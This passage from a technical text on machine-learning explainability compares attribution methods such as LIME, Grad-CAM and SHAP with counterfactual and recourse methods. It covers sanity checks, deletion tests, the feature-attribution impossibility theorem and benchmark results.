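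### Models whose reasoning is known

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues tested explanation methods on logical formulae, where they could calculate how much each input mattered. They define an input's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before this one can flip the answer. In "False or False", changing either input flips the answer, so each has a responsibility of 1. In "True or True", each input can flip the answer only after the other has changed, so each has 1/2. In "True and False", the False has 1 and the True has 0.

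They generated ten random formulae for each size from 3 to 10 variables. One family of formulae used only "and" and "or", while the other also used "not" and "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They trained a small network to 100% accuracy on each formula, explained its answer for every possible input, and measured how far each explanation's distribution of importance was from the true responsibilities. The table gives this divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match, for formulae with 10 variables.

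| Method | Access | "And" and "or" only | With "not" and "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | Outputs | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Gradient × input | Gradients | 0.487 | 0.342 |

The test did not include LIME, but KernelSHAP, a close relative, did poorly. "Exclusive or" shows one reason. If both inputs are True, the answer is False and changing either input flips it, so each has a responsibility of 1. But if False stands for a missing input, both Shapley values are 0, because adding the first True makes the answer True, adding the second makes it False again, and the two effects cancel when averaged over both orders. The word "bad" in "not bad" got a value of 0 for the same reason.

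B-ReX, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues' own method, estimates responsibility directly. KernelSHAP uses a different definition of importance, which partly explains its poor score. The ranking also changed when they counted how often a method put exactly the right inputs at the top. On a formula that joins two "exclusive or" pairs with an "and", the plain gradient did this 77% of the time, B-ReX 64% and KernelSHAP less than 1%. Passing this test shows that a method can recover one definition of importance for small logical rules, which is weak evidence about how well it works on photographs.

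The correct heat map for a photograph is unknown, but a researcher can make part of the photograph irrelevant to a model's output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified VGG16 by permanently setting to zero the weights that connect the bottom nine of the last feature maps' 14 rows to the rest of the network. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, therefore cannot affect the output. The modified network had the right label among its top five for 87.0% of test photographs, compared with 90.4% without this change.

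They then made two sets of 100 images, one by joining real photographs and the other with an image generator. Each image shows one animal above another of the same kind, with the lower one in the invisible strip. For each heat map, they calculated the square root of the sum of squared values inside the strip, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map. The correct result is 0%. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the joined photographs and 21.6% on the generated images, Score-CAM averaged 19.9% and 18.5%, and Grad-CAM++ averaged about 29% on both.

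These percentages make the error look larger than it is. A uniform map would score 49% on this measure, and a map that scores 22% has only about 5% of its squared values in the strip. Even so, any highlight in the strip is an error, and a reader would take it as evidence that the network used the second animal.

HiResCAM scored exactly 0% because it multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which is zero in the disconnected cells. But its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% has no effect on the network's output. The cells still in use respond to pixels well below their own position, so a reader relying on the maps would wrongly dismiss more than a third of the image.

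Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyzed a simpler network with random weights, in which one convolutional layer feeds a linear layer that ignores the lower half of the image. They proved that with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't completely black, and its guaranteed minimum rises with brightness. The proof covers only untrained networks, and the experiment tested only one trained network. Neither result applies to a standard ResNet explained at its last layer, where pooling gives every cell of a map the same weight.

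### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test that researchers still use. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, progressively from the output layer down, and compared the heat maps with the originals at each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

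Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training.

Some results depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost at once. The method therefore seems to fail only when a researcher ignores the signs. Grad-CAM passed overall, but on one measure of visual similarity, SSIM, its maps for the Inception v3 network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

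Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that researchers shouldn't use the randomization test to rank methods. A method that returned new random noise each time would get an almost perfect score, because its maps before and after randomization would have nothing in common. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their good result may come from the noise.

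Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, no later layer can, whatever its weights, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, connections that carry values past a layer unchanged keep the scores correlated even after that layer's weights become random. When Binder and colleagues covered regions of the image and measured the effect on the score, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient and integrated gradients, which reverses the result of the randomisation test.

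Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two pictures, only one of which was relevant to the task. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, because their maps highlighted only the relevant picture when the network was trained and both pictures when it was untrained.

Failing the test is still a serious warning when all the weights are randomised, because a map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network can't help anyone find a fault in the trained one. Passing it shows only that the weights influence the map. The test is not very informative for LIME, which uses only the model's outputs, so its explanations will normally change whenever randomisation changes those outputs.

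### Deleting parts in order of importance

The deletion test removes parts of an input from most to least important and records the model's score after each step. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly. Suppose an image has four parts and the scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, starting with the complete image. The result is the area under this curve, with the horizontal axis scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each step has a width of 1/4 and a height equal to the average of its two scores:

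$$\frac{1}{4}\,(0.7 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.375$$

A random order might give 0.9, 0.85, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an area of

$$\frac{1}{4}\,(0.875 + 0.725 + 0.45 + 0.2) = 0.5625$$

A lower area is better, so the explanation beats this random order by 0.1875. The comparison is essential because an area of 0.375 could be poor for an image whose score drops sharply after any deletion. Averaging several random orders is safer, since a single one may do well by chance. The insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important parts first, so a higher area is better.

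Both tests check only how an explanation ranks the parts. In the earlier example, the two LIME explanations of "not bad" assigned weights of 0 and +0.13 to "bad", but they get the same area because both rank "not" first. As with ablation, duplicated information can also make a correct explanation look wrong, because deleting one copy doesn't change the model's output.

The main objection is that a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the damage rather than the missing information. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* gives an example from text. Two sentences are identical except that one ends in "good" and the other in "bad", and a classifier labels them positive and negative. An explanation picks out the last word of each. Deleting that word leaves the same fragment in both cases, so whichever label the classifier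 gives it, one of the sentences keeps its original label and the test counts the explanation of that sentence as a failure.

One remedy is to retrain the network, as in ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Sara Hooker and colleagues published in 2019. ROAR deletes the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trains a new network on the result, and measures the loss of accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with deleted pixels, a loss of accuracy points to missing information. However, the new network may not rely on the same regions as the original. If the original relied on one of two equally informative regions, the new one can learn to use the other, and accuracy won't fall even though the explanation was right. Retraining for every method and every level of deletion also takes a lot of compute.

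Inpainting keeps the original network and fills the deleted regions to match their surroundings. ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Yao Rong and colleagues published in 2022, replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. A generative model can produce a more realistic filling, but it may restore what the test was supposed to remove. If a dog's head is deleted from an image, the model will probably draw a new one, and the classifier's score will stay high. Binder and colleagues use a simpler compromise, replacing each region with a blurred copy of itself.

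*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* proposes changing the features an explanation selects instead of deleting them. If an explanation attributes the prediction "student" to the age group 10–16, the test substitutes other age groups and checks whether the prediction changes. An explanation method's score is the number of flipped decisions divided by the total size of the edits, so it is high when small edits often flip the decision.

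Deletion and insertion tests can also rank the same methods differently. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with RISE on 200 images of defective products. On a ResNet, Grad-CAM scored far better on deletion (an area of 0.413 against 0.886), while RISE scored better on insertion (0.905 against 0.846). The same pattern appeared on a Swin transformer, so reporting only one test could have made either method look better, depending on the test chosen.

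*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that optimises the two areas directly. This is reasonable for a user who cares about exactly those areas, but a good result on them is then no longer independent evidence. A good result also doesn't show whether an explanation helps its reader. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness measure all poorly predicted how useful heat maps were to people.

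### Repeating the explanation

The cheapest check is to run the same method again on the same input. Grad-CAM returns the same map, while LIME's weights vary because its samples are random. A harder version changes the input slightly and compares the two explanations. Bodria and colleagues measure this with

$$L_x = \max_{x'}\frac{\lVert e_x - e_{x'}\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}$$

where e<sub>x</sub> is the explanation of x, and x′ ranges over similar inputs. A high value means that a tiny change to the input can produce a very different explanation.

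Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a method that gave every image the same map would be perfectly stable. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight image networks with the same 1,000 photographs. Attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers, was the most stable, but its maps were nearly flat and rarely singled out anything. An explanation that changes abruptly, on the other hand, may be right if the model's behaviour changes abruptly at that point.

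Researchers can also retrain the network and check whether the explanation stays similar. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained ten copies of each of several networks to judge how authentic images looked, changing only the random starting point. Grad-CAM's maps were highly consistent across the copies, while the regions LIME ranked as most important overlapped less. LIME's surrogates also matched the networks only moderately well. Explanations that differ between copies aren't necessarily wrong, since two equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of an image.

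### How often methods and measures disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found frequent disagreement across models and types of data. Of the practitioners interviewed for the paper, 84% had encountered the problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve it.

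Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different effects. LIME, for example, measures different effects with a narrow kernel than with a wide one. Explanations that agree may still be unfaithful to the model, since LIME and KernelSHAP can both miss the effect of deleting "bad" from "not bad".

Different tests also give conflicting results. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods using 20 measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. If the measures of one quality captured the same thing, they would all rank a method similarly. On images, a method's ranks were significantly closer together than random ranks in only about 27% of cases for Score-CAM and three other methods, but in a large majority for KernelSHAP and two gradient-based ways of estimating Shapley values. The review *Local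 Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that a method at the top of one faithfulness ranking is often at the bottom of another.

A random map is a useful control in these tests, and a high rank for it is a reason to distrust the measure that gave it. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, added three dummy methods, including random maps, to a comparison of nine real ones in order to find unreliable measures. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which covers aerial and satellite images, found that random maps can score well on robustness.

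### Testing a counterfactual

An attribution summarises the model's behaviour over many possible inputs, so no single output can confirm it. A counterfactual describes one altered input, and running the model on that input shows whether the counterfactual is valid. The test should use the exact values the recipient will see. If a lender's letter rounds £41,260 down to £41,000, the lender should test £41,000.

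A valid counterfactual shows that a particular change is enough to alter the model's decision, but it doesn't show whether other changes would do the same. In "False or False", changing the first input makes the answer True. A counterfactual that reports this change is correct, but it doesn't show that changing the second input would also have worked. In "True or True", changing either input alone leaves the answer True, so the smallest counterfactual changes both.

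Restoring a counterfactual's changed features one at a time shows whether each change was necessary, and takes one more query per feature. Finding other sets of changes that would alter the prediction requires new searches.

### LIME and Grad-CAM compared directly

Nishankar and colleagues provide the most informative recent comparison, because they apply both methods to the same photographs and to networks of very different designs. ResNet-50 is convolutional, ViT-B/16 is a standard vision transformer, and the others are newer variants or hybrids. In the table, "pointing" is the share of images in which the brightest point of the map falls inside a box around the object. "Faithfulness" is the correlation between the importance of groups of pixels and the fall in the score when those groups are deleted. "Instability" is the largest change in the map after small changes to the image, so lower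 is better.

| Network | Pointing: Grad-CAM | Pointing: LIME | Faithfulness: Grad-CAM | Faithfulness: LIME | Instability: Grad-CAM | Instability: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.229 | 0.015 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.013 | −0.051 | 1.94 | 1.68 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.052 | −0.248 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | −0.005 | −0.255 | 0.18 | 1.79 |
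| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.093 | −0.162 | 0.29 | 3.18 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.005 | 0.037 | 0.21 | 1.50 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.149 | 0.097 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.114 | 0.038 | 1.70 | 1.63 |

Grad-CAM was ahead on five of the eight networks for pointing, seven for faithfulness and six for stability. It was also 56 times faster, taking 27 milliseconds per explanation against about 1,490. On EfficientViT-B2, however, Grad-CAM's brightest point hit the object less often than a random point would (0.61), while LIME's hit it 90% of the time. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the network's form of attention, which spreads information so evenly across the image that the feature maps no longer show where the object is.

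The faithfulness columns are less decisive than they look. Many values are close to zero, and the differences among all the methods were not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, so a region that LIME marked as strong evidence against the class counted as strong evidence for it. This may have put LIME at a disadvantage, but it did not affect Grad-CAM, whose maps have no negative values.

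A second faithfulness measure, faithfulness correlation, showed no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). It deletes random sets of 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, which may be too few to affect the score reliably.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) shows that an explanation can point at the object without being faithful to the model. LIME's brightest region hit the object in 93% of images, against 56% for the plain gradient, but LIME did no better than the gradient when the researchers deleted pixels in order of importance. The pointing test is also easy, since the brightest region only has to fall within a box around the object. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of Grad-CAM's map fell within the object's exact outline, the share ranged from 27% to 60%, against 18% for a random map. They didn't run that test on LIME.

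Klein and colleagues found similar results on images, using different networks and many more measures. LIME's median rank for faithfulness was 16th out of 17, while Grad-CAM was average. For robustness, LIME's average rank was 14.5 and Grad-CAM's was 6.5. On three-dimensional medical scans, where Grad-CAM's maps were much coarser, LIME ranked higher for faithfulness, with a median rank of 9 compared with 14 for Grad-CAM.

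LIME does better when a model has fewer inputs. On point clouds, which describe a shape as a set of points in space, it had the best average rank for faithfulness of the 14 methods that Klein and colleagues could apply, but it was still among the least robust. Grad-CAM wasn't one of the 14, and it can't be used on tables either. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared LIME on tables with SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, by scoring how well their rankings of features matched the features' actual effects. A random ranking would score about 0. On California house prices, LIME scored 0.711 and SHAP 0.626. On a dataset with 11 correlated chemical measurements, the scores fell to 0.313 and 0.290.

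## Whether important features show how to change a decision

An explanation can do well on all of these tests and still mislead someone who wants a different decision. If a rejected applicant reads that income mattered most, they will probably try to raise it. But they need to know how the model's output would change with a new input, and an attribution only describes how the model used the current one.

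### A surrogate that fails at the decision boundary

The lender from the section on counterfactual search scores each applicant by the lower of two values, a and b, and approves those who score 5 or more. An applicant with a = 3 and b = 4 scores 3. Near that point, the score rises by one for each unit of a and doesn't change with b. A linear surrogate fitted in a narrow neighbourhood therefore has a slope of 1 in a and 0 in b, and it matches the lender's score exactly wherever a is below b.

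This surrogate predicts approval at (5, 4), but the true score there is 4, so the lender would refuse. Once a exceeds 4, only raising b can increase the score, yet b has a weight of zero in the surrogate.

White-box access alone doesn't fix this, because the gradient at (3, 4) has the same two values. A gradient search can still succeed because it recomputes the gradient as it moves.

A wider neighbourhood leads to a different mistake. Fitting a surrogate to the points (3, 4), (5, 4), (3, 6) and (5, 6), all weighted equally, gives 0.75a + 0.25b − 0.5.

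| Input (a, b) | True score | Narrow surrogate | Wide surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 3 | 2.75 |
| (5, 4) | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| (6, 4) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

The wide surrogate gives b some weight and correctly predicts refusal at (5, 4). But it also predicts refusal at (5, 5), the nearest point that the lender would approve. The smallest change that it predicts would lead to approval is raising a alone to 6, but the lender would still refuse.

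Testing the surrogate's suggestions on the real model catches these errors, but finding a suggestion that works may take a long time. Suppose a program lists every change that the narrow surrogate predicts will succeed, in steps of 0.1, and tests the smallest first. It will test 100 suggestions that fail before it reaches one that requires as large a change as (5, 5). With more than two features, far more of these smaller changes can fail first.

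### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular attribution methods can't reliably answer questions about what would happen if a feature changed. The theorem has four premises:

1. The attributions are complete. They add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a baseline, which is a set of reference inputs such as the training data.
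2. The method is linear. If the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.
3. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. One training example outside it can be enough.
4. The model may be any member of a rich family, which includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

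A one-feature example shows the problem with these premises. Two models score applicants by income, in thousands of pounds, and the baseline is an income of zero. Model A's score is 0.1 up to an income of 20, then rises by 0.02 per thousand. Model B's score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.02 per thousand up to 20, then falls at the same rate. Both models give 0.3 to an applicant who earns 30, so completeness requires the same attribution for income, 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2. But a raise would increase this applicant's score under model A and reduce it under model B.

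The general proof is similar. It keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function farther away to give the attribution any desired value. The attribution therefore can't be used to tell a model in which the feature helps from one in which it hurts.

"No better than guessing" has an exact meaning here. Suppose a user applies some rule that turns the attribution into a yes or no answer to "Would raising this feature raise the score?" The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering yes among all the models for which yes is correct. Its specificity is the lowest probability of answering no among all the models for which no is correct. The theorem states that

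$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on each measure, and always answering yes scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. Both methods total 1 without using any information about the model, and no rule based on the attribution alone can do better. This limit applies to the worst model in the family, so it doesn't imply that the rule is wrong half the time on the networks people actually train.

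### Which methods the theorem covers

The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, including KernelSHAP. It does not cover LIME, whose weights don't have to add up to a particular value. Bilodeau and colleagues also list the plain gradient and SmoothGrad among the methods that lack the required properties.

They don't discuss Grad-CAM, but it falls outside the theorem too, because it has no baseline and its values need not add up to the score. In the 2×2 example, the values add up to 7 before ReLU, while the score is 1. In a network with global average pooling and one final layer, Grad-CAM's values before ReLU are proportional to contributions that do add up to the score, apart from a constant. But everything after the feature maps is then linear, which violates the theorem's fourth premise.

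Falling outside the theorem doesn't make either method reliable, as the lender and the 2×2 example show.

### Assumptions and queries that escape the theorem

If the user knows that the model is linear, all the attribution methods that Bilodeau and colleagues consider recover its behaviour. Knowing only that the model has no very steep slopes isn't enough to make complete and linear methods reliable.

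If a change is small enough, the gradient, where it exists, correctly distinguishes features that affect the output from features that don't. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even at this task, because a distant baseline still influences them. However, a correct answer about tiny changes may be useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the example of gradients on functions made of flat steps. A decision tree is such a function, and its gradient of zero is accurate but doesn't show where the next threshold lies.

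The most general escape is to query the model again. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and the output never changes faster than L per unit. The user picks n random values in that range, runs the model on each, and concludes that the feature matters if the output moves. This never raises a false alarm, and Bilodeau and colleagues give its sensitivity as

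$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, so five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a sensitivity above 90% takes an estimated 20,000 queries, four times LIME's default for text.

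Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved in 2022 that attribution methods whose output varies continuously with the input can indicate the wrong change to the input near a decision boundary, where the right direction of change switches. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, so attributions can fail even when the model is simple. It also shows that scoring groups of features together can avoid the problem.

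### Tests on trained networks

Trained networks might be regular enough for attributions to work in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked if attributions could predict whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

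SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but not on others, and there was no way to predict which. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The image result has little bearing on normal use of LIME because the features were single pixels instead of superpixels, and LIME had only 100 samples to estimate hundreds of weights. The tabular result is more relevant, although those experiments also used random noise around the input instead of LIME's default bins.

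### Are the top features necessary or sufficient?

Applicants usually see a ranking of features, which can mislead them about how to change a decision even when the surrogate is perfect. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a model that answers yes if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the total is 0.55. LIME and SHAP both rank x₁ well above x₂ because x₁ has the larger coefficient. But lowering x₂ alone to 0.49 flips the answer, just as lowering x₁ alone to 0.88 does, so keeping x₁ at 1 doesn't guarantee a yes.

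They use counterfactual searches to measure two properties of a feature. Its necessity is the share of requested counterfactuals that the search finds when it may change only that feature. Its sufficiency is

$$\text{share found with all features free} - \text{share found with this feature fixed}$$

A feature's sufficiency is zero if holding it fixed makes the decision no harder to flip. Only valid counterfactuals that differ from one another count toward this measure.

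Mothilal and Tan measured the necessity and sufficiency of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest for each of 200 people per dataset. They used DiCE and the Wachter method, requesting between one and eight counterfactuals per person. On German Credit, which has 20 features, necessity never exceeded 50% for any of the top three and was often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three changed the decision almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero on German Credit and on Adult, a census dataset for predicting high income. This means that fixing a top feature hardly ever prevented the search from finding eight counterfactuals.

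LendingClub, a dataset of loans, was a partial exception. It includes a loan grade that the lending company assigns based partly on credit scores, and LIME ranked this grade first for 98% of people. Changing the grade alone was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but the grade's sufficiency stayed below 20% in the DiCE searches. The Wachter method gave higher sufficiency values when it had to find more than one counterfactual per person, because it often failed to find several different counterfactuals with the grade fixed.

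Some of these results exaggerate the problem. The German Credit comparison sets one feature against 17 that can change together, which gives the larger group an advantage. Necessity also has to fall as more counterfactuals are requested. For example, a grade with seven levels has only six alternatives, so it can supply at most 75% of eight different counterfactuals. The results for a single counterfactual are easier to interpret. The near-zero sufficiency is stronger evidence, because it shows that the searches could usually flip a decision without changing the feature that LIME or SHAP ranked first.

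Even so, features that LIME and SHAP ranked higher generally had higher necessity. The one exception was the feature that LIME ranked second on the Adult dataset, which was education for most people. A 2026 paper on oil and gas exploration, *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, also found cases in which LIME or SHAP ranked features in a different order from their necessity or sufficiency.

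Features can also be ranked by how often counterfactuals change them. On German Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most often for 98% of people were ranked 13th and 18th on average by LIME. This doesn't prove LIME wrong, since a search may change a feature often only because the distance function gives that change a small penalty.

The differences were larger in a model that used more than 200 features to predict whether a patient would be admitted to hospital. DiCE pointed to triage measurements, LIME to the patient's main complaint, and SHAP to demographic features. Changing the feature that LIME ranked third flipped more predictions than changing the one it ranked first.

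### Recourse from LIME weights in CARLA

Recourse is advice on how to obtain a better decision. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 ways of producing it, including one that relies on LIME. AR, which Berk Ustun and colleagues designed for linear models, uses the model's coefficients to find the permitted changes that require the least effort. A neural network has no such coefficients, so the benchmark fitted a LIME surrogate for each person and gave the surrogate's weights to AR.

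The table shows results for small neural networks on Adult and Give Me Some Credit (GMC), a dataset for predicting financial distress. CEM is a gradient-based search that penalises the number and size of the changes. "Neighbours" is the share of the five nearest records that get the same decision as the counterfactual, so higher is better. Times are in seconds per person.

| Method | What it searches | Success: Adult | Success: GMC | Neighbours: Adult | Neighbours: GMC | Time: Adult | Time: GMC |
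|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR with LIME | Surrogate | 28% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.89 | 1.59 | 0.55 |
| Growing Spheres | Model, outputs only | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CEM | Model, with gradients | 100% | 100% | 0.26 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| DiCE | Model, with gradients | 100% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Wachter | Model, with gradients | 50% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.58 | 15.72 | 0.02 |

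Growing Spheres always succeeded and AR with LIME usually failed, though both have only black-box access. The Wachter method had gradients and still failed for half the people on Adult. Searching the real model therefore mattered more than having gradients. Checking the surrogate's suggestions afterwards was not enough, even though Pawelczyk and colleagues had AR produce 150 suggestions per person and looked for one that worked. They did this because they found that the suggestion requiring the least change often left the decision unchanged.

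Some of these failures must come from AR itself or from how the benchmark used it, because AR also performed poorly on logistic regression, where it had the exact coefficients. There it succeeded for 52% of people on Adult and 39% on GMC. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, it succeeded for 53% of people when it used LIME on the network, but for nobody when it used exact coefficients on logistic regression. The results don't show how much LIME's surrogate contributed to the failures.

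When AR with LIME found a counterfactual, every change in it was needed. Growing Spheres made an average of 3.8 unnecessary changes per person on Adult and 6.6 on GMC, which has only 11 features. DiCE and AR with LIME changed the fewest features, while CEM had the smallest total change. Growing Spheres was the fastest, but on both datasets fewer than half of its counterfactuals' neighbours got the same decision.

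### Newer benchmarks

Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) tested 27 methods in *RecourseBench*, including three that fit a local surrogate (LARR, CVAS and RBR). On linear models, all three succeeded for at least 98% of people on both COMPAS and GMC. On neural networks, LARR's success rate fell to 0% on COMPAS and 78% on GMC, and CVAS's fell to 88% and 82%. RBR succeeded every time, but it changed every feature.

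The next table gives selected results for the GMC network. CoGS is Virgolin and Fracaros's genetic algorithm. Every column after "Success" covers only the counterfactuals that worked, and the times are for 50 people.

| Method | What it searches | Success | Features changed | Distance from the original | Distance from nearest records | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARR | Surrogate | 78% | 10.5 | 1.37 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
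| CVAS | Surrogate | 82% | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| RBR | Surrogate | 100% | 20.0 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 238.6 |
| Growing Spheres | Model, outputs only | 100% | 4.2 | 1.80 | 1.23 | 5.6 |
| CoGS | Model, outputs only | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| DiCE | Model, with gradients | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 348.9 |
| Wachter | Model, with gradients | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 37.7 |

These results support the lesson from 2021 that gradients aren't essential. CoGS nearly always succeeded, usually by changing one or two features, and it was among the fastest methods. The Wachter method produced the counterfactuals closest to the original, but it failed for 30% of people, who may have been the ones who needed larger changes.

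The results are also evidence against rejecting all surrogates. RBR never failed on these two datasets. LARR succeeded for everyone on a network trained on German Credit, despite its 0% on COMPAS, so a surrogate's success on one network is a poor guide to its success on another. Ahmed and colleagues note that advice from a surrogate is only as valid as the surrogate's local fit. They suggest that methods that do much worse on networks than on linear models either assume local linearity or have trouble with strongly curved decision boundaries. They tested at most 50 people per setting and mostly used each method's published settings, so tuning might remove some of the failures.

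In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022) tested whether the type of model affects the search for counterfactuals. They ran DiCE, Growing Spheres, the Wachter method and a method guided by typical examples on decision trees, random forests and neural networks, using five datasets in the 2022 version and 25 in the final one. The type of model made no significant difference. None of the three types was linear, so this result need not contradict the later *RecourseBench*, in which success fell between linear models and neural networks. DiCE and Growing Spheres succeeded every time on both kinds of model in *RecourseBench*, so the two studies agree about those methods.

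Moreira and colleagues rated DiCE best overall and advised against using the Wachter method. Growing Spheres made the smallest and fewest changes in their tests, but on the GMC network its counterfactuals were further from people's original data than those of any other method in the table above. Rankings by distance evidently depend on the data, the distance function and the implementation. Moreira and colleagues also warn that distance and the number of changes are poor guides to quality when a method ignores plausibility, and recommend that someone who knows the subject inspect the counterfactuals.

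*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 14 methods and 18 datasets. No method was best on everything. Two methods that model the distribution of the data, PPCEF and CCHVAE, almost always succeeded and gave plausible results. The Wachter method and CADEX, another search method, stayed closer to the original input but sometimes produced unlikely combinations of values. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features.

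Furman and colleagues also tested methods that look for advice for a whole population. AReS, which looks for one fixed change for everyone, succeeded for only 17% of people in the Adult dataset. GLOBE-CE, which fixes the direction of the change but lets its size vary from person to person, had perfect or near-perfect success.

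## Choosing a method for a model and a reader

No method was best in every test or benchmark, so the choice depends on who needs the explanation and what they will do with it. Answering five questions in a fixed order rules out most methods before anyone has to compare scores.

### Five questions, in order

The choice of method depends first on what the reader wants to know. A reader who asks which parts of the input counted needs an attribution, one who asks what would have had to be different needs a counterfactual, and one who asks which part of the network produced the answer needs an intervention on activations. None of these methods is a good first choice for judging whether a decision is wrong. The model's own confidence is usually a better guide, as the radiology case below shows.

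The next consideration is what the person running the method can read from the model, regardless of the reader's own access. An interface that returns only labels is enough for some counterfactual searches, but it gives LIME very little to fit. Working without gradients also takes far more queries for photographs than for tables.

The third question is what kind of model and data are involved. A random forest has no useful gradients, even when its owner shares the whole model, but a solver can often find the nearest counterfactual to an input. Grad-CAM suits a convolutional network that pools its last feature maps, but needs careful adaptation for a transformer. Counterfactuals usually need a generator for images but not for tables.

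The choice also depends on who will read the explanation. An engineer can interpret a LIME weight that depends on a kernel width, but a loan applicant needs a change that he or she can make.

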